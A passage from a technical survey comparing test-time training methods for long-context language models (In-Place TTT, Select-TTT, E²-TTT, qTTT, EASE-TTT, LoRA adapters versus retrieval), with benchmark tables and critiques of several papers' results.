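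| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.6 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 71.4 |

In-Place TTT fell below the released model in every row. Most of the drop came from the extra training, and the updates then made little difference. This is a harsh test for a method whose published recipe used 35 billion tokens. Ouyang and colleagues' version also built its target from hidden states rather than token embeddings, so it may not match the original. Still, adding In-Place TTT to a model will probably require a large training run.

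TTT-NTP gains from a different calculation at the time of use as well as from its target. Instead of adding up v kᵀ, it looks for the change ΔW that best maps all the keys to their targets at once:

minimize ‖Y − (W_down + ΔW)X‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

The columns of X are the keys, those of Y are the targets, and λ keeps the change small. This problem, called ridge regression, has an exact solution that accounts for the overlaps between keys. For the two tokens above, with W starting at zero and λ at zero, the solution is a matrix with rows (3, −2.25) and (0, 6.25). The query (1, 0) now returns (3, 0), without any of the second value. When Ouyang and colleagues used the plain sum instead, Llama's average fell from 59.7 to 12.6 because the most frequent keys dominated the matrix.

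The regression uses at most the last 8,192 tokens of the prompt. For a 32,000-token prompt, the weight change therefore contains nothing directly from the first three quarters of the text, yet Llama gained 7.5 points at that length. The model keeps its cache and must have used it to reach the earlier text, so the gain comes from using the text better rather than from storing it in the weights.

The size of the gain is also uncertain. Qwen3-4B with TTT-NTP scored 86.7 at 16,000 tokens in the main comparison and 82.4 in a separate test of different targets. On 215 multiple-choice questions about real long documents, cut to 32,000 tokens, TTT-NTP raised Llama's score from 25.6% to 31.2%, where guessing among the four options would score 25%. Llama with extra training but no updates scored 29.3%, or four fewer correct answers than with TTT-NTP.

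### Writing what the question needs

In-Place TTT gives every chunk the same step size, although most of a long text is irrelevant to any one question. *Select-TTT* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested In-Place TTT on LongMemEval-S, which asks 500 questions about chat histories of about 115,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B answered 33.4% correctly without updates and 33.6% with them.

The benchmark marks which sessions contain each answer, so Wu and colleagues could change the step size separately for relevant and irrelevant chunks. Larger steps on relevant chunks raised accuracy from 33.6% to 37.8%, while larger steps on irrelevant chunks lowered it from 34.8% to 29.6%. This is direct evidence that the interference in the two-token example also occurs on realistic text.

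Without such marks, the method has to guess which chunks matter. Select-TTT passes the chunk's hidden vectors through the model's output layer and measures how much probability they give to the words of the question. The score sᵢ is the average loss on those words at the best tenth of positions in chunk i. With T chunks in all, the step size for chunk i is multiplied by

λᵢ = T exp(−sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−sⱼ/τ), up to a maximum of 10

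With τ = 0.1, lowering the score by 0.2 makes the update about 7 times as large. The multipliers average about 1, so the total amount written stays roughly the same. The guesses are often wrong. The top-ranked chunk contained part of the answer only 20% of the time, and at least one of the top five did 58% of the time. This was still about twice as good as ranking chunks by comparing their average vectors with the question's.

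Select-TTT scored 37.4% with Llama, close to the best result with the true answer chunks. It scored 28.8% with Qwen3-4B, against 27.2% without updates and 25.4% with In-Place TTT. Llama's gains were on questions that combine several sessions or depend on dates. Its score on questions about what the user said in a single session fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, so the fast weights did not help with simple recall. On LoCoMo, another set of questions about long conversations, Select-TTT gained about one point over the unmodified models. Like *Self-Guided Test-Time Training*, Select-TTT must update the weights again for every new question.

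### Recall beyond the training length

The methods described so far mostly keep the text available through attention. Results are mixed when fast weights are the only record of older text. The most encouraging results come from E²-TTT, which researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and other institutions introduced in *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026).

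Their model predicts a step size, a momentum factor and a forgetting factor for every token. Applying these one token at a time would be slow, so LaCT averages the momentum factors over a chunk. E²-TTT works out in advance how much each token's gradient will count at the end of the chunk. For a chunk of two tokens that starts with no momentum, the rule from Titans gives

W₂ = γ₁γ₂ W₀ + (γ₂ + β₂) η₁ G₁ + η₂ G₂

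The coefficients of W₀, G₁ and G₂ are single numbers that the software can compute in parallel. It then adds the gradients once per chunk. This gives the same result as updating after every token, provided all gradients use the weights from the start of the chunk.

The researchers trained models with 1.3 billion weights on texts of about 2,000 tokens, with attention limited to the last 512. On the passkey test, E²-TTT scored 95.6% at 2,000 tokens and 93.6% at 16,000, eight times the training length. LaCT fell to 3.0%, and a model with only the attention window scored 2.8%. E²-TTT's fast weights clearly stored the passkey, whereas TTT-E2E scored no better than its window allowed. When the researchers averaged the token-specific factors over each chunk, accuracy at 8,000 tokens dropped from 95.4% to 6.8%, although the averaged model predicted ordinary text just as well. The factors may let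 the model write the passkey strongly and skip the filler around it.

The passkey test is easy in one respect, because its filler is a few sentences repeated many times. When the filler was real text, accuracy fell from 96.8% at 2,000 tokens to 40.6% at 8,000. On three tests of finding facts in real documents, with inputs of at most 2,000 tokens, E²-TTT averaged 43.6%, compared with 53.3% for full attention.

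*Modular TTT* reports a larger gap. Tang and colleagues trained models with 1.45 billion weights on 100 billion tokens in pieces of 4,000, with fast weights in place of attention. Their loss was almost the same as that of a Llama model with equal training, about 2.32 against 2.30. The table gives accuracy on RULER's single-needle tasks, with the range across four versions of the fast-weight model:

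| Length of input | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama baseline | 99.0 | 94.1 | 99.2 | 92.1 |
| Fast weights | 75.1–88.9 | 64.9–79.9 | 46.2–52.9 | 15.0–21.1 |

The fast-weight models were already behind at 1,000 tokens, so inputs longer than the training texts don't fully explain their poor recall. Tang and colleagues also ran LaCT's code with the fast weights switched off. In a model with 160 million weights, the loss was slightly lower without them, 2.777 against 2.798, and at 930 million weights it was practically the same. Most of that design's performance apparently came from sliding-window attention.

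### A recall gain that disappeared

The first version of SR-TTT, which caches the tokens that the fast weights predict worst, reported that the cache raised exact recall of a needle in texts of 2,048 tokens by 23 percentage points, from 3 correct answers out of 30 to 10. Its author, Swamynathan V P, withdrew the result in *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval*.

The test had read the model's prediction one position too late, when the answer token was already in the input, so the model only had to copy it. A model trained on texts that never contained the answer reached 100% on this measure within 100 steps. The cache also let tokens attend to later ones, including the answer. After correcting both errors, Swamynathan compared the plain model and the versions with a cache on identical samples. None reproduced the eight-digit needle in any of the 2,250 paired trials.

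Swamynathan measured two separate causes, the first of which is storage. The fast weights predict every token badly at the start of a text, so a needle there doesn't stand out and almost never enters the cache. By contrast, in texts of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, the cache held 49% to 66% of the digits of needles placed in the middle. Swamynathan considers it plausible that the same bias affects *Titans*, which uses a closely related measure of surprise.

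The second cause is that the model has trouble finding the right entry. It still scored 0 out of 450 when Swamynathan forced the needle into the cache. The cache matches entries by content and ignores their positions, so eight stored digits look nearly alike and the model can't identify which comes next. Training the attention directly on the correct entry raised that entry's share of attention from 0.06 to 0.15, but accuracy stayed at about 17% per digit, against 10% for guessing. At that rate, the model would get all eight digits right less than once in a million attempts. The model also added the cache's output at only about 8% strength.

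These models were very small, with 15.8 million weights and a single training run, so larger ones might do better. Swamynathan suggests storing each entry's position, or a link from each entry to the next. The next-token target in In-Place TTT creates such a link by binding each token's key to the tokens that come after it, but the correction doesn't test this combination.

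## Query-only training: keeping the full text and adjusting attention

Query-only training keeps the whole text in the KV cache and uses gradient steps only to change how the model attends to it. Bansal and colleagues released the method, which they call qTTT, in December 2025 and presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. Every token keeps its own entry in the cache, so training only has to help attention find the right one. With LIFT, Cartridges and the TTT-E2E models of Tandon and colleagues, a detail that training misses can be lost permanently.

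Query-only training saves no memory, since the cache for a full Llama 3.1 window still takes 16 GiB. Storing the changed query matrices, which have 4,096 × 4,096 numbers in each of the 32 layers, would add 1 GiB for each text. Later researchers trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on the query matrices instead, and these adapters would take 8 MiB.

### Score dilution

Bansal and colleagues prove two facts about a single attention head that has one relevant token to find. Suppose m irrelevant tokens have scores no more than Δ below the relevant token's score. The relevant token's share of attention is then at most

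1 / (1 + m e^(−Δ))

If 1,000 tokens have attention scores within 2 points of the relevant token's, its share of the attention is at most 0.7%. If the text becomes ten times as long and contains ten times as many near-matches, the limit falls to 0.07%, even though the question and the relevant passage are the same.

The other result gives the gap that prevents this. In a text of T tokens, the relevant token gets a share of at least 1 − ε if its score exceeds every other score by at least

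log( (T − 1)(1 − ε) / ε )

For a share of 90%, ε is 0.1. The gap must be log(9 × 999), or about 9.1, at 1,000 tokens, and log(9 × 99,999), or about 13.7, at 100,000 tokens. Each tenfold increase in length adds about 2.3.

This worst case assumes that all the other tokens score just below the limit. If only 100 of the 100,000 tokens are near-matches and the rest score far lower, a gap of about 6.8 is enough. Training can evidently produce large enough gaps for easy needles, since frontier models had near-perfect recall on the 512,000-token prompts in *LEAPS*.

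Other researchers respond to dilution by changing the attention formula. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives the same logarithmic requirement and replaces the exponential with entmax, a function that gives exactly zero attention to tokens scoring far enough below the best one. The score gap needed with entmax doesn't depend on the length of the text. With entmax's parameter at 1.5 and one relevant token, a gap of 2 is enough.

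*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures on collections of up to a million tokens to dilution and studies two remedies. One multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the collection's size. The other uses the first 16 layers to score every document and lets only the 256 highest-scoring documents take part in attention in later layers.

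Sharper attention helps with some tasks more than others. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026), logarithmic scaling raised a model's accuracy from 92% to 98% on a needle test with several keys at 16,000 tokens, but only from 17% to 19% on a test of following chains of variables. These remedies apply the same rule to every text, whereas qTTT adapts the queries to each text.

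### One reading and 32 short steps

In the main experiments, qTTT works as follows:

1. The model reads the whole text once, and the software stores the keys and values of every token.
2. The software picks a random span of 128 consecutive tokens.
3. The model predicts each token of the span from the text before it, computing new queries but using the stored keys and values.
4. A gradient step on the next-token loss changes the query matrices in all layers and no other weights.
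5. After 32 such steps, the model answers the question with the new query matrices and the old cache.

Training all the weights would make the cache useless after the first step. Even a change to an MLP alters the inputs to all later layers, which changes their keys and values, so the model would have to reread the whole text for every step. Bansal and colleagues estimate that 32 steps over a text of 100,000 tokens would take as much computation as generating 3.8 million tokens.

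New query matrices also make the cache outdated, because they change how the document's tokens would attend to one another, and therefore the keys in every layer after the first. qTTT ignores this effect. This seems harmless, because *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* reports that results for random-span training with and without a frozen cache never differ by more than 1.6 points.

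### Thinking tokens at the same cost

Many models spend extra computation on a hard question by writing out intermediate reasoning, or thinking tokens, before the answer. Bansal and colleagues argue that a few training steps are a better use of that computation on long texts. To make the comparison fair, they work out how many thinking tokens equal a given amount of training. On a long text, most of the computation for a new token goes into comparing its query with all the stored keys. A token in a training span needs the same comparison, and the backward pass roughly doubles the computation. This gives

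thinking tokens ≈ 2 × steps × span length

The 32 steps of 128 tokens therefore equal 8,192 thinking tokens. The paper also equates 8,000 thinking tokens with 16 steps of 128 tokens, but by this rule those steps equal only 4,096. The paper's other examples, 8 steps of 512 tokens and 10 steps of 400, fit the rule.

Bansal and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why thinking should fail. The fraction of the relevant passage's value vector that a thinking token can carry is at most the share of attention the token gives that passage. If every thinking token gives the passage 1% of its attention, none of them can carry more than 1% of the value vector, and writing more of them doesn't help.

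As Bansal and colleagues acknowledge, the argument holds only as long as no thinking token finds the passage. But thinking tokens have their own queries. Suppose a user asks who runs the company that makes a certain drug. Once the model has written down the company's name, the next queries can match a passage about the company that doesn't mention the drug. So the theory describes what happens when no thinking token finds the passage, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

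### Bugs in code and errors in a bank log

Bansal and colleagues built two tests in which the error stays the same while the surrounding text grows. One is the one-line bug hidden in up to 10,000 lines of code from the open-source language model OLMo. In one example, an attention function leaves out the division by √d. The other test is a log of 25 to 500 bank transfers with a single error, such as wrong arithmetic, a negative balance or a duplicate payment. The model has to give the type of error and the transaction number.

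The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. Attention is the share that falls on the faulty line or transaction, averaged over all layers and heads:

| Task and length in tokens | Thinking: accuracy (%) | Thinking: attention | qTTT: accuracy (%) | qTTT: attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 512 | 50.0 | 0.64 | 45.7 | 0.58 |
| Code, 2,050 | 21.6 | 0.38 | 41.6 | 0.51 |
| Code, 7,450 | 17.2 | 0.26 | 28.0 | 0.42 |
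| Code, 10,000 | 10.0 | 0.12 | 20.2 | 0.35 |
| Bank log, 512 | 36.0 | 0.46 | 28.0 | 0.42 |
| Bank log, 2,536 | 6.0 | 0.22 | 14.4 | 0.41 |
| Bank log, 5,120 | 2.5 | 0.11 | 10.0 | 0.36 |
| Bank log, 9,560 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 8.4 | 0.25 |

Thinking did better on the shortest inputs, and qTTT did better from about 2,000 tokens on. Attention on the faulty line fell much more slowly with qTTT, which supports the dilution explanation.

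The bank log results also show the limits of that explanation. With qTTT, attention on the faulty transaction hardly changed between 512 and 2,536 tokens, yet accuracy fell by half. At 9,560 tokens, the faulty transaction received a quarter of the attention, but the model still answered incorrectly more than 90% of the time. To notice the error, the model has to check balances against earlier ones, which better search doesn't do.

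The qTTT figures use the best of six learning rates for each length. This inflates them only a little, because any rate between 0.000001 and 0.00003 gave 17.8% to 20.2% accuracy on the longest code. But at a rate of 0.0001, accuracy fell to 1%, far below that of thinking.

### Real documents

Bansal and colleagues then tested Qwen3 models on two existing benchmarks. LongBench-v2 has multiple-choice questions about long documents, code, tables and conversations, with four options each. ZeroScrolls combines questions about documents with summarization. The table gives average scores, where "plain" means that the model answers without thinking or training:

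| Model | LongBench-v2: plain | Thinking | qTTT | ZeroScrolls: plain | Thinking | qTTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.4 | 26.5 | 35.1 | 18.3 | 20.7 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 33.5 | 39.6 | 18.4 | 23.9 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.3 | 42.3 | 48.8 | 24.1 | 30.0 | 34.6 |

For the 4B model, the abstract reports average gains of 12.6 and 14.1 points over the plain model. The gains over thinking, the paper's main comparison, are 6.1 and 8.6 points. Guessing would score 25% on LongBench-v2.

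qTTT's lead shrinks further when the model it is compared with uses its thinking budget better. The 4B model scored 36.6 on LongBench-v2 and 28.2 on ZeroScrolls when it wrote eight separate answers with about 1,000 thinking tokens each and the software took a majority vote. qTTT scored about 3 and 4 points higher, respectively.

The gains on LongBench-v2 were largest where the evidence is scattered. On dialogue histories, the 4B model scored 30.8 with thinking and 43.6 with qTTT. That subset has only 39 questions, so the difference is five answers in a single run. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, improved from 61 to 74 on code repositories, but on dialogue histories it scored slightly higher with thinking (77.9) than with qTTT (75.5).

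qTTT mostly did not improve summaries. On the meeting summaries in QMSum, the 4B model's score fell from 10.9 to 8.6 with qTTT, and the 8B model's score also fell. On government reports, the 4B model's score rose from 24.9 to 33.5, but Qwen3-32B's fell from 26.7 to 26.0. Bansal and colleagues suggest that writing quality limits these scores more than the ability to find passages does. A summary also draws on the whole text, so there is no single passage for attention to concentrate on.

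Later tests by other researchers found much smaller gains. *Self-Guided Test-Time Training* reports a run of qTTT on Llama 3.1 8B and on a version of Qwen3-4B trained specifically for thinking, each tested on two benchmarks and two ranges of length, up to 128,000 tokens. qTTT raised the score in four of the eight cases and lowered it in the other four, with changes between −2.0 and +3.3 points and an average gain of about half a point. That run used 16 training steps instead of 32, which may account for some of the difference. The Qwen model could also write up to 32,768 tokens before answering, and without qTTT it scored 40.4 on LongBench-v2, slightly higher than the ordinary Qwen3-4B scored with qTTT.

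*Exploring The Effectiveness of Test Time Learning In LLMs for Long Contexts* reports a similar limit for label-free updates at test time. On the RULER benchmark, these updates helped with short inputs, but the benefit stalled or reversed between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens.

### Reported running times

Bansal and colleagues timed the method on an Nvidia A100, an older chip than the H100. For Qwen3-8B with 128,000 tokens of text, reading took 354 seconds and the 32 training steps added 20. At 8,000 tokens, reading took 22 seconds and training again added 20. Training therefore added about 6% to the processing time for the long text and nearly doubled it for the short one.

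The timing figures look calculated rather than measured, which is a reason to distrust them. The added time for the 8B model is 20.48 seconds at all three lengths tested, to the hundredth of a second, although by the paper's own formula it should grow with the length of the text. The smaller models' added times are also constant, at 8.19 and 13.66 seconds. The three times match 8,192 tokens processed at 400 tokens per second for the 8B model and at 1,000 and 600 for the smaller ones.

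In the same tables, the 32 steps are equivalent to only 77 to 1,434 thinking tokens, depending on the model and the length, rather than 8,192. If those counts were right, the thinking baseline used up to 100 times as much computation as qTTT and still performed worse. But the paper's derivation implies that the ratio of thinking tokens to steps should barely depend on length, so the tables and the derivation can't both be correct.

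The reading times are also very long. By the cartridge calculation, an 8-billion-weight model would read a similar text in about ten seconds on an H100. On a fast server, 20 seconds of training would be most of the wait.

### What the proof covers

The theoretical case for qTTT rests on a loss that rewards attention on the relevant token, −log(share of the relevant token). For a single head with fixed keys, one gradient step on the query gives

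q ← q + (η / √d) (k* − Σⱼ share(j) kⱼ)

Here k* is the key of the relevant token, and the sum is the average key under the current attention. The step moves the query towards k* and away from that average.

Suppose a query of (2, 0) attends to one relevant token with key (1, 0) and nine irrelevant tokens, each with key (0.8, 0.6), and that η and √d both equal 1. The relevant token scores 2 and the others 1.6, so it gets 14% of the attention. One step moves the query to about (2.17, −0.51) and raises the share to 19%. After three steps, the share is 30%. Bansal and colleagues prove that a small enough step always raises the relevant token's share, and that it helps most when attention is spread over many tokens, as it is on long texts.

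But this step requires knowing in advance which token is relevant, and the algorithm doesn't have that information. It trains with the next-token loss on random spans, so a span from the middle of a contract trains the queries to find whatever helps to continue that paragraph. This may adapt them to the document's vocabulary and layout, but the proof doesn't cover it. The proof is also about changing a single query vector, while the algorithm changes the matrices used to compute every token's query.

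The spans also cover little of a long text. The chance that at least one of 32 random 128-token spans contains a particular token is about 4% in a 100,000-token document and about 33% in a 10,000-token one. So if random-span training improves the search for a passage in a long document, it usually does so without training on the passage itself.

*Self-Guided Test-Time Training* tested how much the choice of spans matters. On LongBench-v2, the Qwen model scored 40.4 without training, 38.9 after training on random spans, and 45.9 after training on spans of similar length that GPT-5.5 picked with access to the correct answer. The correct answer isn't available in real use, so 45.9 is a rough upper limit.

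When the small model picked the spans itself, after reading the text and the question, it gained 1.0 point on texts under 64,000 tokens and 4.6 points on texts between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. If it failed to copy out any valid span, the software used random spans instead. This happened on 7% to 8% of the LongBench-v2 questions, where the model could see the answer options, but on 40% of the open-ended questions that Llama received from another benchmark.

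### EASE-TTT: pointing attention at selected evidence

*EASE-TTT*, from June 2026, makes the same objection to random spans and goes further by replacing the next-token loss. It trains attention directly to look at the passages that seem relevant. The software first cuts the text into chunks of about 512 tokens, placing boundaries where the next token suddenly becomes hard to predict. It then scores each chunk s by how much it helps the model predict the words of the question q:

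r(s) = loss(q) − loss(q with s placed before it)

The four best chunks become the evidence. The training target is a distribution π over all positions in the text, which puts 60% of the attention on the evidence and spreads the other 40% over the rest. In a text of 32,000 tokens with 2,048 tokens of evidence, a position in the evidence gets about 22 times as much as a position elsewhere. The software trains LoRA adapters on the query matrices for 15 steps to minimize

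KL(π ‖ a)

where a is the model's actual attention over the text at the last token of the question, averaged over the heads of layer 14. The model then answers from the full text.

This loss is much closer to the one in Bansal and colleagues' proof. For a single head, the gradient step has the same form, with k* replaced by the average key under π. The guarantee now depends on selecting the right chunks. The score favours chunks that share material with the question, so it could easily miss the later links in a chain of facts, which may share no words with the question.

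The researchers tested three small models on six question-answering tasks from LongBench, with texts of up to 32,768 tokens. The scores are averages over the six tasks:

| Model | Full text, no training | qTTT | EASE-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.5 | 22.4 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 25.0 | 28.7 | 30.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19.7 | 25.3 | 25.8 |

EASE-TTT had the best average for every model, but it beat qTTT by only 0.5 to 1.9 points, while qTTT beat the untrained models by 2.9 to 5.6. Most of the gain therefore came from training on random spans, the part the theory explains least. One possible reason, which nobody has tested, is that these tasks are scored by word overlap with a short reference answer, and training on the document may bring the model's wording closer to that answer.

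Llama gained least from the change. On MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer, it scored 13.2, compared with 15.4 with qTTT. The choice of layer may have contributed. Llama 3.2 1B has only 16 layers, so layer 14 is close to the last, and the researchers found that middle layers work best for this loss.

A comparison on Qwen3-1.7B separates the choice of text from the choice of loss:

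| Training | HotpotQA | QASPER | MultiFieldQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | 29.9 | 39.1 |
| Next-token loss on random spans (qTTT) | 33.4 | 37.2 | 43.3 |
| Next-token loss on selected chunks | 30.5 | 37.0 | 43.7 |
| Attention loss on selected chunks (EASE-TTT) | 36.6 | 39.2 | 44.6 |

With the next-token loss, selected chunks did no better than random spans, and on HotpotQA they lost the whole gain. This conflicts with the GPT-5.5 experiment, in which better spans raised the score by 7 points under the same loss. The selection may explain the difference, since GPT-5.5 knew the answers and the chunk score only measures a link to the question. Replacing the chunk score with BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, gave results within a point on all three tasks, so the choice between these two selection methods matters less than the loss.

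The attention loss takes more time. On the three tasks in the table, EASE-TTT averaged 9.1 seconds per question, compared with 6.7 for qTTT. The researchers tested no model larger than 1.7 billion weights and note that larger models could benefit less because they may already use long texts better.

The random spans in qTTT don't depend on the question, so one round of training could serve every question about the same document, although Bansal and colleagues didn't test this. EASE-TTT and Select-TTT need a new round of training for each question.

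## Adapters compared with retrieval and long prompts

Most tests of test-time training compare a model trained on a document with the same model given the document in its prompt. They leave out retrieval, which many companies already use. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared all three on the same questions in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*. They trained ordinary LoRA adapters on documents, then tested them against retrieval and the full prompt, and in combination with each. They also measured how much one adapter can hold and what happens when a text is split across several.

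### How much one adapter holds

The capacity test used an invented phone book. Each entry pairs a made-up name with a ten-digit number, and only an exact match counts as correct. A second test used CounterFact, a set of false statements that contradict what the model has already learned, such as "Paris is in Italy". The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, with adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 trained on 1,000 to 20,000 tokens of these facts.

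At each rank, accuracy stayed high up to a certain amount of text and then fell sharply. Raising the rank increased that amount, but with diminishing returns. Adapters stored the most text per trainable parameter at a very low rank, around 4.

Back and colleagues report adapter capacity in tokens, and a phone book entry takes roughly 20 to 27 tokens, depending on the tokenizer. In one experiment, rank-4 adapters remained accurate with 8,000 tokens each, so a small adapter can hold at least 300 to 400 phone numbers. An adapter of that rank on all seven weight matrices in every layer of Llama 3.1 has about 10.5 million parameters, or some 30,000 for each phone number, and at 20 MiB it is several hundred times the size of the phone book's text. An adapter's size in bytes is therefore a poor guide to how many arbitrary facts it can store.

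The training schedule may explain part of the limit, since some of the adapters that seemed to have reached capacity may have been undertrained. Every adapter trained for 1,500 steps with eight examples per step, regardless of the amount of text. If each example was one entry, the model saw every entry of an 8,000-token phone book 30 to 40 times, but every entry of a 64,000-token phone book only four or five times.

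Adapters on the MLPs alone beat adapters on attention alone in every test, and adapters on the first half of the layers generally worked better than adapters on the second half. Doc-to-LoRA and In-Place TTT also modify the MLPs.

### What to train on

To compare training formats, Back and colleagues took the introductions of 15 recent machine learning papers and asked 30 questions about each. GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 0 to 10. Llama scored 3.19 after training on the original text and 5.89 after training on 40 generated question-answer pairs per paper. The pairs also scored higher than summaries or rewordings alone. Mixing all four formats gave the highest score, 6.82, but used about three times as many tokens as the pairs alone. Qwen gained less, rising from 4.59 with the original text to 5.41 with the pairs, and no mixture added more than 0.25.

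The test consisted of questions, so the pairs had an advantage that might not carry over to other tasks. The quality of the pairs also mattered, since adapters trained on pairs written by GPT-4.1 beat those trained on pairs the small models wrote for themselves.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *TSUBASA*, found an even larger penalty for raw text when they trained Qwen3-8B on a user's past conversations. The trained model scored an F1 of 6.07 on questions about the user. The untrained model scored 28.10 with three retrieved remarks in its prompt and 41.22 with a whole conversation session. They attribute the trained model's low score to its memorizing small talk, while the questions require it to connect facts from different times.

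### Choosing and merging adapters

Since small adapters store more per trainable weight, splitting a collection among many of them should increase total capacity. The phone book test confirmed this under ideal conditions. With 64,000 tokens of entries, one rank-32 adapter lost accuracy, and so did the model with the whole phone book in its prompt. Eight rank-4 adapters, each trained on an eighth of the entries, remained accurate. Together they have as many weights as the rank-32 adapter, but they also received eight times as many training steps in total, and the test supplied the right adapter for each question.

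In practice a router has to choose which adapter to use. Back and colleagues gave each of the 15 papers its own adapter and, as in retrieval, picked one by comparing the question's vector with those of the papers. This did worse than a single adapter trained on all 15. The wrong adapter changes the model's weights to fit an unrelated paper, while retrieving the wrong passage leaves the weights unchanged.

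Merging the three most likely adapters reduces the risk of choosing the wrong one. Adding up their weight changes, as Doc-to-LoRA does for its chunks, ruined the answers. Doc-to-LoRA's hypernetwork trains on such sums, but each of these adapters had trained alone, at full strength. Dividing the sum by three repaired most of the damage but left the one useful adapter at a third of its strength. The most reliable method was TIES, which drops the smallest changes in each adapter, decides for each remaining weight whether the increases or the decreases are larger in total, and averages only the changes in that direction. With TIES, three merged adapters came close to the single adapter trained on everything.

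Merging adapters loses information even when the right ones are chosen. In another test, Back and colleagues merged exactly the adapters for the papers that the questions came from. Scores were highest with one adapter and fell as each one was added, up to five.

### The same questions with an adapter, a search or the text

The main comparison used two sets of questions about long texts. NarrativeQA has questions about whole stories, and the comparison used 40 stories of 10,000 to 20,000 tokens each. People wrote the questions from summaries, so an answer may depend on several distant scenes. QuALITY has four-option multiple-choice questions on 115 articles, and the evidence for an answer is often in one place. The split adapters covered chunks of 2,048 tokens for stories and 768 for articles.

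The table gives ROUGE-L for NarrativeQA and the percentage of correct answers for QuALITY:

| Model works from | Llama 3.1 8B: NarrativeQA | Llama 3.1 8B: QuALITY | Qwen3-8B: NarrativeQA | Qwen3-8B: QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 13.08 | 32.01 | 16.35 | 26.06 |
| One adapter for the whole text | 27.05 | 42.42 | 25.78 | 44.10 |
| Best-matching chunk adapter | 19.95 | 37.83 | 19.13 | 39.46 |
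| Three chunk adapters, merged | 22.42 | 42.42 | 21.15 | 46.26 |
| Retrieved passages | 29.20 | 63.79 | 31.15 | 64.53 |
| Full text in the prompt | 33.81 | 70.20 | 35.22 | 72.89 |
| One adapter and full text | 35.39 | 64.12 | 32.34 | 67.49 |
| Three merged adapters and passages | 35.55 | 60.34 | 37.64 | 64.31 |
| Three merged adapters and full text | 38.78 | 69.22 | 37.23 | 76.26 |

The table omits the combination of one adapter with retrieved passages because, for all four models in the study, its published QuALITY scores are identical to the scores for the adapter alone. This is almost certainly a copying error.

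With no text in the prompt, the adapters scored lower than both retrieval and the full prompt. For Llama, one adapter gave about two thirds of the improvement that the full text gave on NarrativeQA, but only about a quarter on QuALITY. One reason could be that ROUGE-L gives partial credit for a roughly right answer, while a multiple-choice question about a detail gives none.

Back and colleagues conclude that adapters work best as a complement to the text. Counting the two smaller models, three merged adapters with the full text beat the full text alone in seven of eight cases, by 1.8 to 9.7 points. The exception is Llama 3.1 8B on QuALITY, where the full text alone beat every combination. Adding one adapter for the whole text to the full prompt lowered the QuALITY scores of both 8-billion-weight models by more than 5 points.

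The strength of the adapter may matter more than its content here. A single chunk adapter, applied at full strength, made the model worse at using the full text in seven of the eight cases. With Qwen3-8B, it cut the NarrativeQA score from 35.22 to 24.48. Merging with TIES trims and averages the adapters, so part of its benefit may come from weakening them. Testing one adapter at reduced strength would check this.

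The merged adapters probably add no evidence beyond what retrieval already puts in the prompt. The router picks adapters with the same vectors that the search program uses to pick passages, so both most likely chose the same three chunks. The adapters still raised NarrativeQA scores by more than 6 points for both larger models, while their QuALITY scores fell slightly. Training may have taught the models to phrase answers like the references, which ROUGE-L rewards. But phrasing can't explain all of the gains, because the smaller Qwen3-1.7B also gained about 12 points on multiple-choice questions.

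Zhang and Wang test a similar combination on Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. They retrieve short notes about the user and add an adapter trained by context distillation, and report that this improved F1 on direct and multi-step questions by 17% to 49%. F1 is also higher when an answer matches the reference's wording, so the same doubt applies.

### Evidence in more than one adapter

For all four models, splitting a story among several adapters did worse on NarrativeQA than using one adapter. Suppose an early chunk says that Anna's brother owns the mill, and a much later one says that the mill burned down. A reader asks what happened to the property of Anna's brother. The router finds the early chunk because the question mentions Anna and her brother, but the later chunk mentions neither, so the router may not select the adapter trained on it.

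Merging both adapters is not enough either. As in self-study for cartridges, no training example connected the two chunks. To answer, the model has to recall the mill from one adapter and use it to recall the fire from the other while generating the first words of its answer. It could write down the first fact before recalling the second, as the reasoning models of Chaudhry and colleagues do, but the merge has also weakened both facts. A story of 15,000 tokens makes about eight chunks, so three adapters would still leave most of it out.

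Putting the text back removes the dependence on the router. Both passages are then in the cache, and attention can go from the question to the mill and from the mill to the fire, whatever the adapters contain. In most cases, the full text also helped the split adapters more than retrieved passages did, because a search program has the same difficulty as the router in finding the second passage.

### Above 100,000 tokens

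Back and colleagues ran a smaller test on longer documents. It used 20 texts from ∞Bench, scored by ROUGE-L, and 30 from LongBench-v2, which have 101,000 to 364,000 tokens:

| Model works from | ∞Bench: Qwen3-8B | ∞Bench: Qwen3-1.7B | LongBench-v2: Qwen3-8B | LongBench-v2: Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter | 24.37 | 17.91 | 30.00 | 23.33 |
| Three merged adapters | 23.49 | 20.41 | 30.00 | 36.67 |
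| Retrieved passages | 32.80 | 30.46 | 20.00 | 16.67 |
| Full prompt | 30.89 | 14.30 | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| Three merged adapters and passages | 32.10 | 31.39 | 16.67 | 30.00 |
| Three merged adapters and full prompt | 34.92 | 29.60 | 33.33 | 26.67 |

The LongBench-v2 columns show very little. All the scores are multiples of one thirtieth, so they probably come from 30 questions with four options each. Guessing would get 7 or 8 right on average, and the methods got between 5 and 11. The full prompt also can't have included all of the longest documents, because Qwen3 accepts at most about 131,000 tokens.

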